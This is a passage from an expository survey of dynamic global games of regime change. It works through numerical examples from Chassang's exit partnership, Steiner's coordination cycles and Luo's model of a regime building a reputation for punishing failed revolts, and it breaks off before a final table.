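By contrast, only one equilibrium remains if the size of the shocks stays the same and private signals become extremely precise. The shared belief about θ then covers both dominance regions and everything between them, so the usual global-games argument applies.

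### Why better information can create equilibria and then remove them

Both results appear in the example if the shocks have a standard deviation of 0.1. The table gives approximate figures for what can happen in the second period at different values of β.

| β in period 2 | Possible cutoffs: people attack if their estimate is below |
|---|---|
| 2 | −20 |
| 100 | −0.4, 0.25 or 0.46 |
| 10,000 | 0.50 |

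With β at 2, the cutoff is −20, and nobody would plausibly have an estimate that low, so there is in effect no second attack. With β at 100, almost nobody attacks at the cutoff of −0.4 either, because a person would have to underestimate a regime of strength 0.2 by six times the typical error. The other two cutoffs are close to the 0.25 and 0.47 of the fixed-strength game. With β at 10,000, only one equilibrium remains, and people attack in it.

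When the regime's strength changes between attacks, more precise signals have two opposing effects. People rely less on the fact that the regime survived, so a new attack can be an equilibrium as well as no attack. But they are also less sure whether their estimates are higher or lower than other people's, which favours a single equilibrium. The first effect is stronger at intermediate precision and the second at very high precision.

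The turning point depends on the size of the errors in people's estimates relative to the effect of the shocks. In the example, hidden shocks create a blurred boundary, roughly 0.08 wide, between regimes that fell in the first period and regimes that survived. At β = 100 the typical error is 0.1, so the boundary is still sharp by comparison, and people can infer a good deal from survival about where others' estimates lie. At β = 10,000 the typical error is 0.01, so the shared belief changes only gradually across the range of estimates people might have, and the person at the cutoff again treats every attack size as about equally likely.

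The number of equilibria therefore depends on the order of the limits. There are still three if the shocks shrink while β stays at 100, but eventually only one if β grows while the shocks stay at 0.1. In the second case, the equilibrium cutoff approaches the risk-dominant threshold of 0.5, and the first failed attack gives the regime no lasting protection.

An actual crisis involves some hidden shocks to the regime's strength and some errors in people's estimates of it, so neither limit describes the crisis exactly. Which limit is the better guide depends on how large the shocks are relative to the errors, and both are hard to measure.

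### When people have private news about a changing regime

In the versions above, people receive private signals about the fixed part of the regime's strength but none about the shocks. It would often be more natural to assume that each person follows the regime's current strength as it drifts, but then a single estimate no longer summarises what she knows.

Suppose strength follows a random walk with steps of standard deviation 1, and in each period everyone receives a signal of precision 1 about the current strength. The other numbers are as in the running example. One speculator's signals are −2 and then 1, and another's are 4 and then −1. Both estimate the regime's current strength at 0.4 and are equally confident, but the first thinks strength has risen from about −0.2, while the second thinks it has fallen from about 1.8.

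The two speculators now take into account that the regime survived the first attack, which required a strength above 0.217 at the time. The first speculator had put the chance of this at only about 25 per cent, so she raises her estimate of the regime's current strength to 0.8. The second had thought survival almost certain and raises hers only to 0.41. Although they started with the same estimate, the second may now attack while the first stays out.

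A rule for attacking in period 2 therefore has to cover every pair of signals, and a rule for period 10 has to cover every sequence of ten, whereas the fixed-strength game required only a single number for each period. Angeletos and colleagues call working with such rules far less tractable, "if at all feasible".

If people are short-lived, each person can again base her decision to attack on a single number, her own signal. A new cohort arrives each period, and its members know only that the regime has survived and what their own signals show about its current strength. The signal is enough because everyone in the cohort starts from the same belief. This is the previous cohort's starting belief with all strengths at or below the last threshold removed, the rest rescaled, and the result spread out by one random step. The small-shock result still holds, and there can still be several equilibria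 when the steps are small.

Assuming short-lived players makes the model somewhat less realistic. The assumption might suit a university where new students replace those who protested a few years earlier, but currency traders keep records and remember past crises. Without memory, later cohorts can be better informed only if their signals are better. *Reputation in Repeated Global Games of Regime Change with Exit* (Luo, 2024) also uses short-lived citizens.

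Strength follows the same kind of random walk in the cohort model as in Morris and Shin's, yet the cohort model can have many equilibria where theirs has one. A changing strength therefore doesn't by itself determine the number of equilibria. That depends on whether survival gives people useful shared information about the regime's current strength. It stops doing so once everyone learns the old strength, or if strength changes so much between periods that past survival is a poor guide to the present. When there are hidden shocks, very precise private signals can also outweigh what people learn from survival.

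### Single equilibria without learning from survival

Other dynamic models reach a single equilibrium through assumptions about how choices at different times affect one another. In *Recursive Global Games*, Toxvaerd and Giannitsarou (2007) study games with complementarities across time and use global-games methods to select a unique Markov perfect equilibrium in monotone strategies. In a Markov perfect equilibrium, people respond to the past only through the current state of the game.

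Angeletos and colleagues attribute this result to the condition that actions reinforce one another over time. Repeated attacks on a regime don't meet this condition when people learn from its survival, because a large failed attack discourages later ones. The theorem therefore doesn't conflict with the many equilibria of the repeated game.

*Resolving Indeterminacy in Dynamic Settings* (Frankel and Pauzner, 2000) uses a model without private signals. Workers choose between cottage production, which pays a fixed amount, and manufacturing, which pays more when more people work in it. Everyone observes the number of workers in each sector and an outside condition, such as the price of oil. Workers can switch sectors only when a random opportunity arrives.

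If the oil price never changes, there is a range of prices at which either sector can grow simply because people expect it to. But there is only one equilibrium if the price keeps moving at random. Frankel and Pauzner suppose that at $1,000 a barrel everyone would choose cottage production whatever others did. At $999, a worker choosing a sector knows that the price could easily reach $1,000 before she can move again, and that others would then leave manufacturing, so she chooses cottage production. The same reasoning applies at $998, and so on down. A similar argument works upwards from a price so low that everyone would choose manufacturing.

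Frankel and Pauzner show that the two arguments lead to the same boundary. They construct a boundary from each side, both with the same shape, and compare an indifferent worker on one with an indifferent worker on the other. Both workers expect the same changes in the oil price and the same movements between sectors. If the boundaries were apart, one worker would always face a higher oil price than the other, so they couldn't both be indifferent.

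In this equilibrium, workers' choices still depend on history. At prices between, say, $10 and $50, they choose manufacturing if enough people already work there and cottage production otherwise. But the current size of the sectors matters less as opportunities to move become more frequent. In the limit, the boundary between the two choices is the price at which both sectors would pay equally on average if every size of the manufacturing sector were equally likely. The same averaging gives the threshold of 1 − p in the basic game of regime change.

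The argument requires that prices could eventually make either choice best whatever others do, and that price changes are frequent and last for a while. If the price jumped only rarely, workers could keep moving into one sector between jumps until even a large jump would not reverse the flow. In *Shocks and Business Cycles*, Frankel and Burdzy extend this work to seasonal shocks and to shocks that fade back towards a normal level. They find a unique equilibrium in a model that other economists had used to attribute business cycles to shifts in expectations. Frankel and Pauzner acknowledge that the workers in their model must make complicated calculations, trust others to do the same, and agree on the fine details of how shocks behave.

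In Frankel and Pauzner's model, even arbitrarily small shocks leave only one equilibrium, whereas small hidden shocks leave the many equilibria of the repeated regime-change game almost intact. The difference comes from how long a choice lasts. A worker may be stuck in her sector while the oil price changes, so she has to consider what others will do at prices close to today's. People in the repeated game choose again each period, so the chance that the regime's strength will change tomorrow doesn't affect whether they attack today. An investor who can't withdraw her money for months is more like the worker, while a protester who decides each morning whether to go out is more like an attacker in the repeated game.

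## How does the prospect of losing future play move the threshold?

Attackers in the repeated game can ignore the future, because no single attacker affects the outcome and one who fails can try again at the same cost. Koh and colleagues call this lack of individual influence standard in such games. In *Reputation in the Shadow of Exit* (Luo, 2024), the attackers care only about the current round anyway.

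If one person's choice can end the game, or if a failed attacker has to leave it, the value a player expects from later rounds affects how much risk she will accept now. This moves today's threshold. The value of later rounds also depends on the thresholds people will use in them, so in equilibrium the thresholds and values must be consistent with each other.

### A partnership that either partner can end

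*Fear of Miscoordination and the Robustness of Cooperation in Dynamic Global Games* (Chassang, 2010) studies two players who decide each period whether to stay in a joint arrangement or exit. If either exits, cooperation ends for good. In the terms used so far, the arrangement is the regime and exit is the attack.

The thesis behind the article, *Essays on Coordination, Cooperation, and Learning* (Chassang, 2007), works through a simple partnership. Each period has its own return from cooperating, w, drawn independently of earlier returns. Both partners see w with a small private error and then choose at the same time. One partner's payoffs are:

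| | Partner stays | Partner exits |
|---|---|---|
| Stay | w + λV | w − C + λU |
| Exit | b + U | U |

V is the value of being in the partnership at the start of a period, and λ is the weight a player gives to next period's payoffs relative to this period's. U is what she can get on her own, b is the gain from walking out on a partner who stays, and C is the loss from staying when the partner walks out.

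For any given V, this is a one-shot game between two players, and very small private errors select the risk-dominant action. A player on the border between staying and exiting thinks her partner is equally likely to do either. Setting her average payoff from staying equal to her average payoff from exiting gives the threshold

x = U + (b + C − λU − λV)/2

Both partners stay if the return looks higher than the threshold x and exit if it looks lower. A more valuable future lowers x, so the partnership survives worse returns.

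The threshold also affects V, because partners who exit more readily get less out of the partnership. In Chassang's example, U is 5, λ is 0.7, b is 1, C is 3 and the average return is 3, so the threshold is 5.25 − 0.35V. For each of several guesses about V, the table shows the implied threshold and what the partnership would be worth with that threshold if later periods were worth the guess. The returns follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of either 1 or 0.2.

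| Guess for V | Threshold x | Resulting value, returns vary by 1 | Resulting value, returns vary by 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.50 | 5.81 | 5.01 |
| 6 | 3.15 | 6.36 | 5.56 |
| 7 | 2.80 | 7.07 | 7.49 |
| 8 | 2.45 | 7.89 | 8.59 |
| 10 | 1.75 | 9.65 | 10.00 |

A guess is consistent with equilibrium if the resulting value equals it. When returns vary by 1, this happens only at V = 7.34, where the threshold is 2.68 and the partners stay in about 63 per cent of periods. When returns vary by 0.2, it happens three times:

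| Value V | Threshold x | Chance of staying in a given period |
|---|---|---|
| 5.01 | 3.50 | Under 1% |
| 6.52 | 2.97 | 56% |
| 10.00 | 1.75 | Almost 100% |

If both partners expect the partnership to last, it is worth 10, and they stay for any return above 1.75. If they expect it to end, it is worth little more than going alone, and they leave unless the return is exceptionally good. The private errors determine what happens in each period for a given V, but they don't determine V itself.

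If both partners saw w exactly, any threshold between about −1 and 4.5 would be an equilibrium in this example, but with small private errors only one or three thresholds are. Chassang proves that even strategies that depend on the whole history of play must lie between the most and the least cooperative of these threshold rules.

The middle equilibrium is unstable. If the partners expect V to be 6.7 instead of 6.52, the resulting value is 6.9, which justifies a still lower threshold, and V keeps rising until it reaches 10. If they expect 6.4, V falls to 5.01. The other two equilibria are stable even when the partners are somewhat unsure of each other's thresholds. For example, if it is common knowledge that both thresholds are between 1 and 2.9, and the partners' signals are precise enough, repeated reasoning about each other's best replies leads both to a threshold of about 1.75. Chassang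 calls this local dominance solvability. It resembles the elimination argument in the one-shot game, except that it has to start from some shared idea of how the partners behave.

The *Supplement to "Fear of Miscoordination and the Robustness of Cooperation"* (Chassang, 2010) proves that there is always a single equilibrium when returns vary enough. When returns are spread widely, few of them fall between one threshold and a slightly different one, so a change in the threshold affects the value of the partnership too little to justify the change.

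### The cost of being the one who stays

The loss C has no effect on the best equilibrium when w is common knowledge. Each partner knows the other will stay, so neither expects to suffer the loss. In the example, the best threshold is −1 whatever the value of C.

With private errors, C enters the threshold directly. Suppose returns vary by 0.2 and C rises from 3 to 5. If the partners still expected V to be 10, their threshold would rise from 1.75 to 2.75, and they would exit in about 11 per cent of periods. That would reduce V to 9.5, which raises the threshold to 2.92. V then falls to 8.1 and the threshold rises to 3.41, and after one more step V is only 5.1. The only remaining equilibrium has a threshold of about 4.5, and the partners exit almost immediately.

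Yet partners almost never suffer this loss when their signals are very precise. Chassang shows that the two partners' thresholds can't differ by more than twice the largest possible error in their signals, so they nearly always stay together or leave together. The risk of the loss still breaks up the partnership, because a partner whose signal is at the threshold has to treat the loss as an even chance.

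If the return is practically the same in every period, a simpler test applies. Cooperation can survive if a player gains more by staying when her partner stays than she loses by staying when her partner exits, assuming in both cases that successful cooperation would last forever. At a constant return of 3, staying with a partner who stays gives 3 now and 7 from future play, which is 4 more than the 6 from exiting. A player who stays with a partner who exits loses C − 1.5, so cooperation can survive if C is below 5.5. C = 5 passes this test, but the calculation above shows that a modest variation in returns is enough to destroy cooperation.

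Fear of being left behind can even reverse a prediction. Chassang considers two people whose joint project adds to their ordinary incomes. Take an income of 4 or 20, and suppose that cooperation adds 1, that cheating a cooperating partner adds 1.5 for one period, and that being cheated costs 3. If satisfaction rises with the logarithm of income, the lowest λ at which cooperation can last is:

| Income | With common knowledge | With small private errors |
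|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.30 | 0.87 |
| 20 | 0.33 | 0.79 |

Richer partners need to be slightly more patient under common knowledge, because an extra unit of income matters less to them. But when there are private errors, it is poorer partners who need more patience, because losing 3 of their 4 units of income would be a disaster. For this kind of utility function, Chassang proves that wealth makes cooperation easier at every income level if a partner loses more from being cheated than it gains from cheating.

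These results also apply to some games in which nobody leaves. In another of Chassang's examples, two competing firms restrict their output, and if either one breaks the arrangement, both go back to ordinary competition for good. The end of cooperation then works like exit. But when a regime has thousands of opponents, no single opponent can end the game, so the prospect of losing future play has to affect their choices in some other way.

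### When good prospects tomorrow prevent action today

In *Coordination Cycles*, Steiner (2005) assumes that people who take part in a risky joint action may lose access to later rounds, as when an investor goes bankrupt or a fund manager is fired. Each person is too small to affect the outcome, but her choice affects her own chance of playing in the next round.

In the simplest version, each investor can invest only once. The state of the economy, w, is drawn afresh each round, and investing pays w − 1 plus the share of people who invest. New investors replace those who have used their chance. A person at the threshold treats every share as equally likely, so she expects a share of one half and a payoff of w − ½. Investing also means giving up her place in later rounds. If V is the value of still having that place next round, the threshold is

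½ + λV

In this game, a more valuable future raises the threshold because players risk losing more by investing now. It lowered the threshold in Chassang's partnership, where staying was the risky action but also the way to preserve future play.

When the final round is known, we can find the thresholds by working backwards from it. In one of Steiner's examples, λ is 0.8 and w is nearly constant, with a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.01.

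| Rounds left after this one | Investors act if w is above | Value of being able to invest |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.48 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.38 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 6 | 0.66 | 0.16 |
| 7 | 0.63 | 0.13 |
| 8 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| 9 | 0.74 | 0.24 |

In the last round there is no future play to lose, so everyone invests and earns about 0.60. One round earlier nobody invests, although the economy is just as good. If they all invested they would earn 0.60 each, more than the 0.48 that waiting is worth, but none of them can count on the others to give up the next round's opportunity. In still earlier rounds, the final round is further away and worth less, so the threshold falls. With eight rounds left, it is low enough that players invest about 40 per cent of the time. That makes the opportunity valuable again, which discourages investment in the round before.

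The threshold therefore rises as a boom approaches and drops sharply when the boom arrives. An outside observer would see confidence rise and fall with hardly any change in the economy, even though each round has only one equilibrium.

Steiner applies the same idea to currency attacks. A speculator whose attack fails goes bankrupt with probability k. If the attack succeeds, the peg is gone and nobody has any future profits, whether or not they took part. Only a failed attack therefore has an extra cost, equal to λkV. When a successful attack pays 1 − p and a failed one costs p, as in the basic game, the collapse threshold becomes

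θ\* = (1 − p)/(1 + λkV)

With no future, the threshold is the familiar 1 − p. Steiner's example sets p at 0.3, k at 0.5 and λ at 0.9, and has a peg whose strength stays very close to 0.67. In the last round the threshold is 0.70, so the peg falls. One round earlier, speculators look forward to a profit of 0.7, which lowers the threshold to 0.53, so the peg is safe. In effect, the fear of missing that profit raises the critical probability from 0.30 to 0.47. Counting back from the last round, the threshold doesn't return to near 0.67 until nineteen rounds remain.

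So a peg can be safe today because speculators expect it to be easy to break later. The peg's strength in each round is independent of its strength in the last, so this safety doesn't depend on what speculators learned from earlier attacks, as the tranquil periods do in the 2007 model of Angeletos and colleagues.

The same mechanism can link crises in countries that have no direct connection. Steiner considers two emerging markets that share a pool of investors. Investing in either one may bankrupt an investor and shut her out of both. In his example, when the value of future rounds rises from 3.2 to 4, the economic state needed to attract investment rises from 0.73 to 0.84 in one country and from 0.79 to 0.86 in the other. The average states are 0.78 and 0.82, so both countries go from probable investment to probable crisis together, although neither crisis causes the other.

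Without a known final round, there is no fixed last value to work backwards from, and there may be many equilibria. In the investment example, one of these is steady. If investors expect a threshold of about 0.616 in every round, the opportunity to invest is always worth about 0.145, which in turn justifies a threshold of 0.616. Steiner's argument that thresholds must still fluctuate in such cases therefore goes too far when play has no end. With a final round, however, the values almost never exactly equal the steady level, and working backwards magnifies any gap.

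Chassang's partnership doesn't produce lasting cycles of this kind, because a better future also improves the present. The supplement shows that even if the partners' thresholds change with the date, play either stays close to a stable equilibrium throughout or ends up close to an unstable one.

The future may also offer a second chance to join the same action. In *Strategic Delay and Coordination Efficiency in Global Games* (Park, Touri and Vasconcelos, 2026), people can act at once, or wait, see how many have acted, and then join for a smaller payoff. The more the later payoff counts, the fewer people act early. But the total number who act may be higher than in a one-stage game, because those who wait can follow. In a very large crowd, they can infer the difficulty of the task exactly from the early turnout. Park and colleagues then assume that everyone still waiting joins whenever a joint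 effort can pay off. The result depends heavily on this assumption, because once the difficulty is known, it could also be an equilibrium for everyone still waiting to stay out.

### When a failure only interrupts play

In all these games, a mistake can deprive someone of all future play. *Repeated Coordination with Private Learning* (Basu, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2018) studies a game that continues after both success and failure, so a mistake need not have that effect. The state is high or low and never changes. Two players decide each period whether to invest, at a cost of c. A player who invests gets 1 − c if the state is high and the other player invests too, and otherwise loses c. Every period, each player receives a new private signal about the state and sees what the other does.

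Over time both players become nearly certain of the state, but that alone doesn't guarantee they will coordinate. A player who is sure the state is high may still worry that the other has had a run of bad signals. Never investing is an equilibrium whatever they learn. No signals are good enough to make a player invest regardless of what the other does, so the elimination argument can't start from high signals.

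Basu and colleagues construct equilibria in which the players do succeed. Both first wait and collect signals. They then enter an investment phase, in which each invests if she is confident enough that the state is high. If either fails to invest, both stop for a fixed number of periods, collect more signals, and try again. Eventually, both invest forever if the state is high and stop for good if it is low.

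The pauses give a player who has had bad luck time to correct her beliefs, and the threat of a pause discourages her from holding back when she is reasonably confident. With c = 0.5 and λ = 0.9, for example, the proof works with pauses of at least 41 periods, or longer if the signals are weak. A player then invests whenever she thinks the state is more than 60 per cent likely to be high. A permanent stop would be a stronger threat, but the players could never recover from a run of bad signals.

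The prospect of future investment can also make a player accept worse odds today. In a single round with c = 0.5, she would need to think the high state at least 50 per cent likely, even if she was certain that the other player would invest. In the repeated game with λ = 0.9, this lower bound falls to about 9 per cent, because investing now may keep a profitable phase going, though players in a particular equilibrium may need to be much more confident.

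Coordination on the right action is possible however little the players care about the future. If they are very patient, they can also earn almost as much as if they had known the state from the start, because the initial wait reduces their total payoff only slightly. These outcomes are not guaranteed, since there is still an equilibrium in which nobody ever invests. But the results show that it matters a great deal whether exit is permanent. In Chassang's partnership with widely varying returns, there is a 37 per cent chance each period that a poor return will end cooperation for good, even though the next period's return might be excellent. If the players could pause and try again, they could wait for a better return.

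## Can a regime deter revolt by a reputation for punishment when one defeat ends the game?

In Chassang's partnership and Steiner's investment game, players weigh today's risk against what they could earn later. A regime that faces revolts also has a future to protect, and it may try to do so by making people fear the punishment for a failed revolt. Luo (2025), in *Reputation and Risk in Regimes*, starts from the puzzle of why many autocrats punish dissent harshly even after they have defeated it, when harsh punishment brings sanctions, costs money and damages a government's credibility.

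Luo has revised the model several times, and some of the conclusions have changed. The model first appeared in 2024 as *Reputation in Repeated Global Games of Regime Change with Exit*, and by October 2025 it had become part of a more general paper, *Reputation in the Shadow of Exit*.

### Punishing rebels who have already lost

In each period the regime's strength, θ, takes an independent random value around a mean of μ. Citizens receive private signals of θ and decide whether to revolt. If the revolt succeeds, each rebel gains 1 and the game ends. If it fails, each rebel suffers a punishment of c, which the regime chooses. The critical probability p is therefore c/(1 + c), and when private signals are almost exact, the collapse threshold is 1 − p, or 1/(1 + c).

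The regime earns 1 − κ(c) in each period it survives, where κ(c) is the payoff it loses by punishing. It earns nothing after it falls. It discounts next period's payoffs by a factor of λ. Before each new period begins, everyone sees how harshly the regime punished in the previous one.

Let s(c) be the chance of surviving one period when citizens expect a punishment of c. If the regime could bind itself to punish by c in every period, the value V(c) of being in power at the start of a period would satisfy V = s(1 − κ + λV), so

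V(c) = s(c)(1 − κ(c)) / (1 − λs(c))

As a running example, suppose strength follows a bell curve with mean 0.7 and standard deviation 0.2, that κ(c) = c²/4, that λ = 0.9, and that private signals are almost exact.

| Punishment c | Collapse threshold | Chance of surviving a period | Value V(c) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 7% | 0.07 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 57% | 1.08 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 84% | 2.60 |
| 1.25 | 0.44 | 90% | 2.88 |
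| 1.5 | 0.40 | 93% | 2.55 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 97% | 0 |

The regime does best by promising a punishment of about 1.25. A harsher one would deter more revolts, but it would cost more than the extra safety is worth. At c = 2 the regime spends everything it earns on repression.

The regime can't simply make this promise, because it punishes only after a revolt has failed. By then the danger has passed for that period, and punishing lowers the regime's payoff by 0.39 with no immediate benefit, so a regime that thought only of the current period would let the rebels go. Citizens foresee this, expect no punishment and have nothing to lose by revolting, so they all revolt. The regime then survives only if its strength exceeds 1, which happens 7 per cent of the time.

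In the one-shot policy-trap model, a government raises the cost of attacking before citizens decide whether to attack. In Luo's model, the regime can influence citizens only through what they expect it to do afterwards, which they judge mainly from its past behaviour.

### Why the usual reputation argument may fail

The Stackelberg payoff is the most a player could earn by committing to an action in advance and being believed. Pei and Li (2020), in *Equilibrium Behaviors in Repeated Games*, define the Stackelberg action as the action that is best for the long-lived player once others respond to it. In the running example, the action is a punishment of 1.25 and the payoff is 2.88.

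A player who can't commit may still get close to this payoff if others think there is a small chance that it is a commitment type, meaning a player that always takes the same action, whatever the consequences. A strategic player can then imitate the commitment type. Fudenberg and Levine proved the standard result, restated in *Stochastic Control Approach to Reputation Games* (2016), that a patient player who faces an endless series of short-lived opponents can guarantee itself almost the Stackelberg payoff, however small the chance that it is the commitment type.

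The proof depends on how fast opponents learn. Suppose citizens think there is a 1 per cent chance that the regime is a commitment type that always punishes. Whenever they give punishment at most an even chance and the regime punishes anyway, the probability they assign to the commitment type at least doubles. It can double only six times without exceeding 100 per cent. So if the regime always punishes, there are at most six periods in which citizens give punishment an even chance or less. Six bad periods make little difference to the total payoff of a patient enough player.

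But this assumes that the player survives all six periods. If citizens see only a 1 per cent chance of punishment, the expected punishment is 0.0125 and the collapse threshold is 0.99. The regime then has an 8 per cent chance of surviving the period. One act of punishment might convince everyone, but the regime will probably fall before it can punish anyone, however patient it is.

Exit also makes the average payoff over time, economists' usual measure for very patient players, uninformative. A regime that can be overthrown in every period eventually falls, so its average over an endless future tends to zero whatever it does. Luo therefore compares total payoffs, which still distinguish a regime that lasts a long time from one that falls at once.

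The Stackelberg action itself now depends on patience. These are the best punishments in the running example for different values of λ:

| Weight on the future λ | Best punishment | Cost of punishing | Chance of surviving a period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.86 | 0.18 | 79% |
| 0.5 | 0.98 | 0.24 | 84% |
| 0.9 | 1.25 | 0.39 | 90% |
| 0.99 | 1.45 | 0.53 | 93% |

A regime that cares more about the future has more to lose from a revolt, so it will spend more to prevent one. Luo proves that this holds generally and calls it the curse of patience. The result contradicts the intuition that a ruler who expects to stay for decades will be gentler than one who expects to leave soon. An appendix to the 2024 version lets a defeated regime stay in the game, losing only that period's earnings. The best punishment then does not depend on the regime's patience (it is 0.86 in this example), and the standard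 reputation result applies again.

### When punishing is worth the cost

A reputation for punishment can still deter revolt, because the regime decides whether to punish only after it has survived. The risk it has just run no longer affects that decision. It weighs what it would lose by punishing against the future benefit of being feared.

Luo's main theorem concerns Markov equilibria, in which history affects behaviour only through citizens' current beliefs about the regime's type. Suppose first that citizens know the regime is strategic. Its actions cannot change that belief, so in a Markov equilibrium they cannot change citizens' behaviour. The regime therefore never punishes, everyone revolts in every period, and its value is V(0).

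Now suppose that citizens think the regime may be a commitment type that punishes by c*, the best punishment. If a strategic regime punishes by any other amount, it reveals that it is strategic, and its value from then on is V(0). If it keeps punishing by c* and citizens expect it to, its value is V(c*). It prefers to punish if

κ(c*) ≤ λ(V(c*) − V(0))

In the running example the left side is 0.39 and the right side is 2.52, so the condition holds easily. It fails if λ is below about 0.28, because the regime then values the future too little for its reputation to be worth the sacrifice.

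When the inequality is strict, this is the only Markov equilibrium. If citizens instead expected a strategic regime to show mercy, a surviving regime could make them certain that it was the commitment type by punishing once. Punishing would reduce its current payoff by 0.39 but raise its future value from 0.07 to 2.88. The regime would therefore punish, so citizens would be wrong to expect mercy.

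Citizens might also expect the regime to punish only some of the time, which it would do only if it were indifferent between punishing and not punishing. In the example, this requires its reputation to be worth only 0.51 in the next period, and citizens must then put the chance of punishment at about 32 per cent. Each punishment they see would therefore multiply the probability that the regime is the commitment type by about three, raising it from 1 per cent to about 3, 10, 30 and then 93 per cent. At 93 per cent the reputation is worth far more than 0.51, so the regime would strictly prefer to punish one period earlier. The same reasoning then applies to each earlier period in turn.

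In the Markov equilibrium, citizens expect punishment from the first period. The regime therefore has a 90 per cent chance of surviving that period, compared with 8 per cent if it first had to build a reputation for punishment.

The private signals are essential too. Suppose citizens know the mean and spread of the regime's strength but have no signals of their own. If everyone else revolts, the revolt succeeds 93 per cent of the time, and only a punishment above 14 would deter anyone. The regime can impose a punishment of 2 at most, so everyone revolting is an equilibrium even if citizens are certain that the regime will punish. Nobody revolting is also an equilibrium if the punishment is at least about 0.0002. Luo shows that without private signals a reputation doesn't reduce the range of payoffs the regime might get, even with the Markov restriction.

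The chain-store game, a textbook model of reputation, shows how much timing matters. A firm with shops in many towns faces a possible competitor in each. According to Pei and Li, such a firm benefits from a commitment to fight but earns more in the moment by letting the rival in. Luo applies the theory of exit to the endless version of this game and, in the abstract of a September 2026 draft, reports "qualified" support for the idea that reputation can replace commitment.

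A simple version suggests why the support has to be qualified. Suppose the firm earns 1 in a town it has to itself and 0.5 in a town it shares, and a price war bankrupts it with probability 0.6. If it never fights, it will share every town and earn half what it would by keeping them all. But if it fights, it has only a 40 per cent chance of surviving to benefit. It won't fight however patient it is, so rivals have no reason to fear it. In Luo's model, a regime doesn't face this risk, because punishing defeated rebels can't bring it down.

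### What happens if citizens can forgive

Without the Markov restriction, citizens can treat two regimes differently even if they hold the same beliefs about both, so even a regime that everyone knows is strategic can punish. For example, citizens might expect punishment until the regime first fails to punish, and all revolt from then on. With these expectations, the regime faces the same choice as before and punishes if the same condition holds.

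Results of this kind, called folk theorems, show that patient players can sustain a wide range of payoffs in a repeated game when future behaviour may depend on the past in any way. In the running example, a regime known to be strategic can get any payoff from 0.07 to 2.88 if citizens can also use public chance events to choose between equilibria.

A possible commitment type rules out the lower payoffs in games without exit, but it need not do so when one defeat ends the game. *Reputation in the Shadow of Exit* contains a counterexample, and a similar one works here. Suppose that citizens expect a strategic regime to show mercy in the first period and to punish by 1.25 from then on. They all revolt forever if it fails to punish later, but not if it spares the first rebels.

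A regime that survives the first period now has no reason to punish, because its future value is 2.88 whether it does or not. If it punishes, citizens conclude that it is the commitment type. If it doesn't, they know that it is strategic but expect it to punish from then on. It therefore doesn't punish, and saves the 0.39. Knowing this, citizens in the first period expect punishment only from the commitment type, and most regimes fall.

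| Prior chance of a commitment type | Threshold in the first period | Chance of surviving it | Value to a strategic regime |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.99 | 8% | 0.27 |
| 10% | 0.89 | 17% | 0.62 |
| 50% | 0.62 | 66% | 2.38 |

With a 1 per cent chance of the commitment type, the regime gets about 9 per cent of its Stackelberg payoff, and it still gets about 9 per cent if λ rises to 0.99. In a game without exit, the bad first period would barely affect a patient regime's payoff.

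The table below brings the four cases together, using the 1 per cent prior for the second row.

| | Behaviour depends only on beliefs about the regime's type | Behaviour may depend on the whole past |
|---|---|---|
| Citizens know the regime is strategic | 0.07 | Anything from 0.07 to 2.88 |
| It may be a commitment type | 2.88 | At least two outcomes, 0.27 and 2.88 |

The Markov restriction is therefore a substantial assumption about how citizens react to mercy. Under it, a single failure to punish destroys a regime's reputation, and everybody revolts in every later period. In the counterexample, the first failure to punish does the regime no harm.

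Luo points out in the 2024 version that the theorem holds without the full restriction, as long as citizens give up on a regime once it has revealed itself as strategic. This assumption might describe a population that reads any amnesty as weakness. It is less convincing where a government can present one amnesty as a special occasion and return to its old policy. Luo also observes that citizens are worse off because they can't vary how they treat a regime that has lapsed. In many repeated games, by contrast, harsh reactions to a lapse help players reach outcomes that are good for everyone.

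### What changed after 2024

The 2024 version made a stronger claim about reputation. Luo argued that once strength varies very little between periods, a patient regime gets nearly its Stackelberg payoff in every pure-strategy equilibrium, where the regime doesn't randomize. *Reputation and Risk in Regimes* repeated the claim in March 2025. The regime in the counterexample doesn't randomize either, so the claim can't be right in general.

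The 2024 proof miscalculates the chance of success for the citizen at the cutoff because it assumes the revolt will be its average size, one half. If the regime's strength is close to 0.7, a revolt of that size fails, so even a tiny punishment seems enough to deter her. But she considers every size equally likely, so she gives a 30 per cent chance to a revolt of 0.7 or more. To deter her, the punishment must raise p above 0.3, which requires c to be above 0.43. In the first period of the counterexample, she expects c to be only 0.0125.

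| 2024 version | Later version |
|---|---|
| A regime known to be strategic never punishes in a Markov equilibrium | Kept |
| With a possible commitment type, there is one Markov equilibrium, in which the regime punishes by c* | Kept, with more general conditions |
| The regime's mean strength must be above one half | Replaced by a threshold of 1/(1 + c*) |
| Reputation secures the Stackelberg payoff in every pure-strategy equilibrium | Dropped |

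The older condition on mean strength is a special case of the newer one, because 1/(1 + c) equals one half when c is 1. The 2024 version also assumed that a punishment of 1 uses up less than the regime earns in a period. Any regime with a mean strength above one half could therefore deter revolt, although it would need more than a token punishment.

The emphasis has also changed. In 2024 Luo presented private signals and reputation as two forces that together guarantee the regime a high payoff. The September 2026 abstract instead begins with how permanent exit can make reputation useless, even to a patient player whose every action is visible.

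### How strong does a regime have to be?

In the Markov equilibrium, the regime falls in a given period if its strength is at or below 1/(1 + c*). Luo lets the errors in private signals vanish first and then reduces the variation in strength. Strength is then almost always close to μ, so the regime almost surely survives the period if μ is above 1/(1 + c*) and falls at once if μ is below it.

For example, suppose that citizens expect a punishment of 1.25, which gives a threshold of 0.44. These are the chances of surviving one period:

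| Standard deviation of strength | μ = 0.4 | μ = 0.5 | μ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 41% | 61% | 90% |
| 0.1 | 33% | 71% | 99% |
| 0.05 | 19% | 87% | Almost 100% |
| 0.02 | 1% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |

The order of the two limits matters because the distribution of strength acts as the common prior, so the less strength varies, the more precise private signals must be to guarantee a single threshold. When the standard deviation of strength is 0.2, the errors in private signals can have a standard deviation of at most 0.1. If strength varies a tenth as much, that maximum is a hundred times smaller.

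It would be a mistake to treat c* in this result as a fixed feature of the regime. The regime chooses its punishment, and the best choice changes as its strength becomes more predictable. With μ at 0.7 and λ at 0.9, the choices are:
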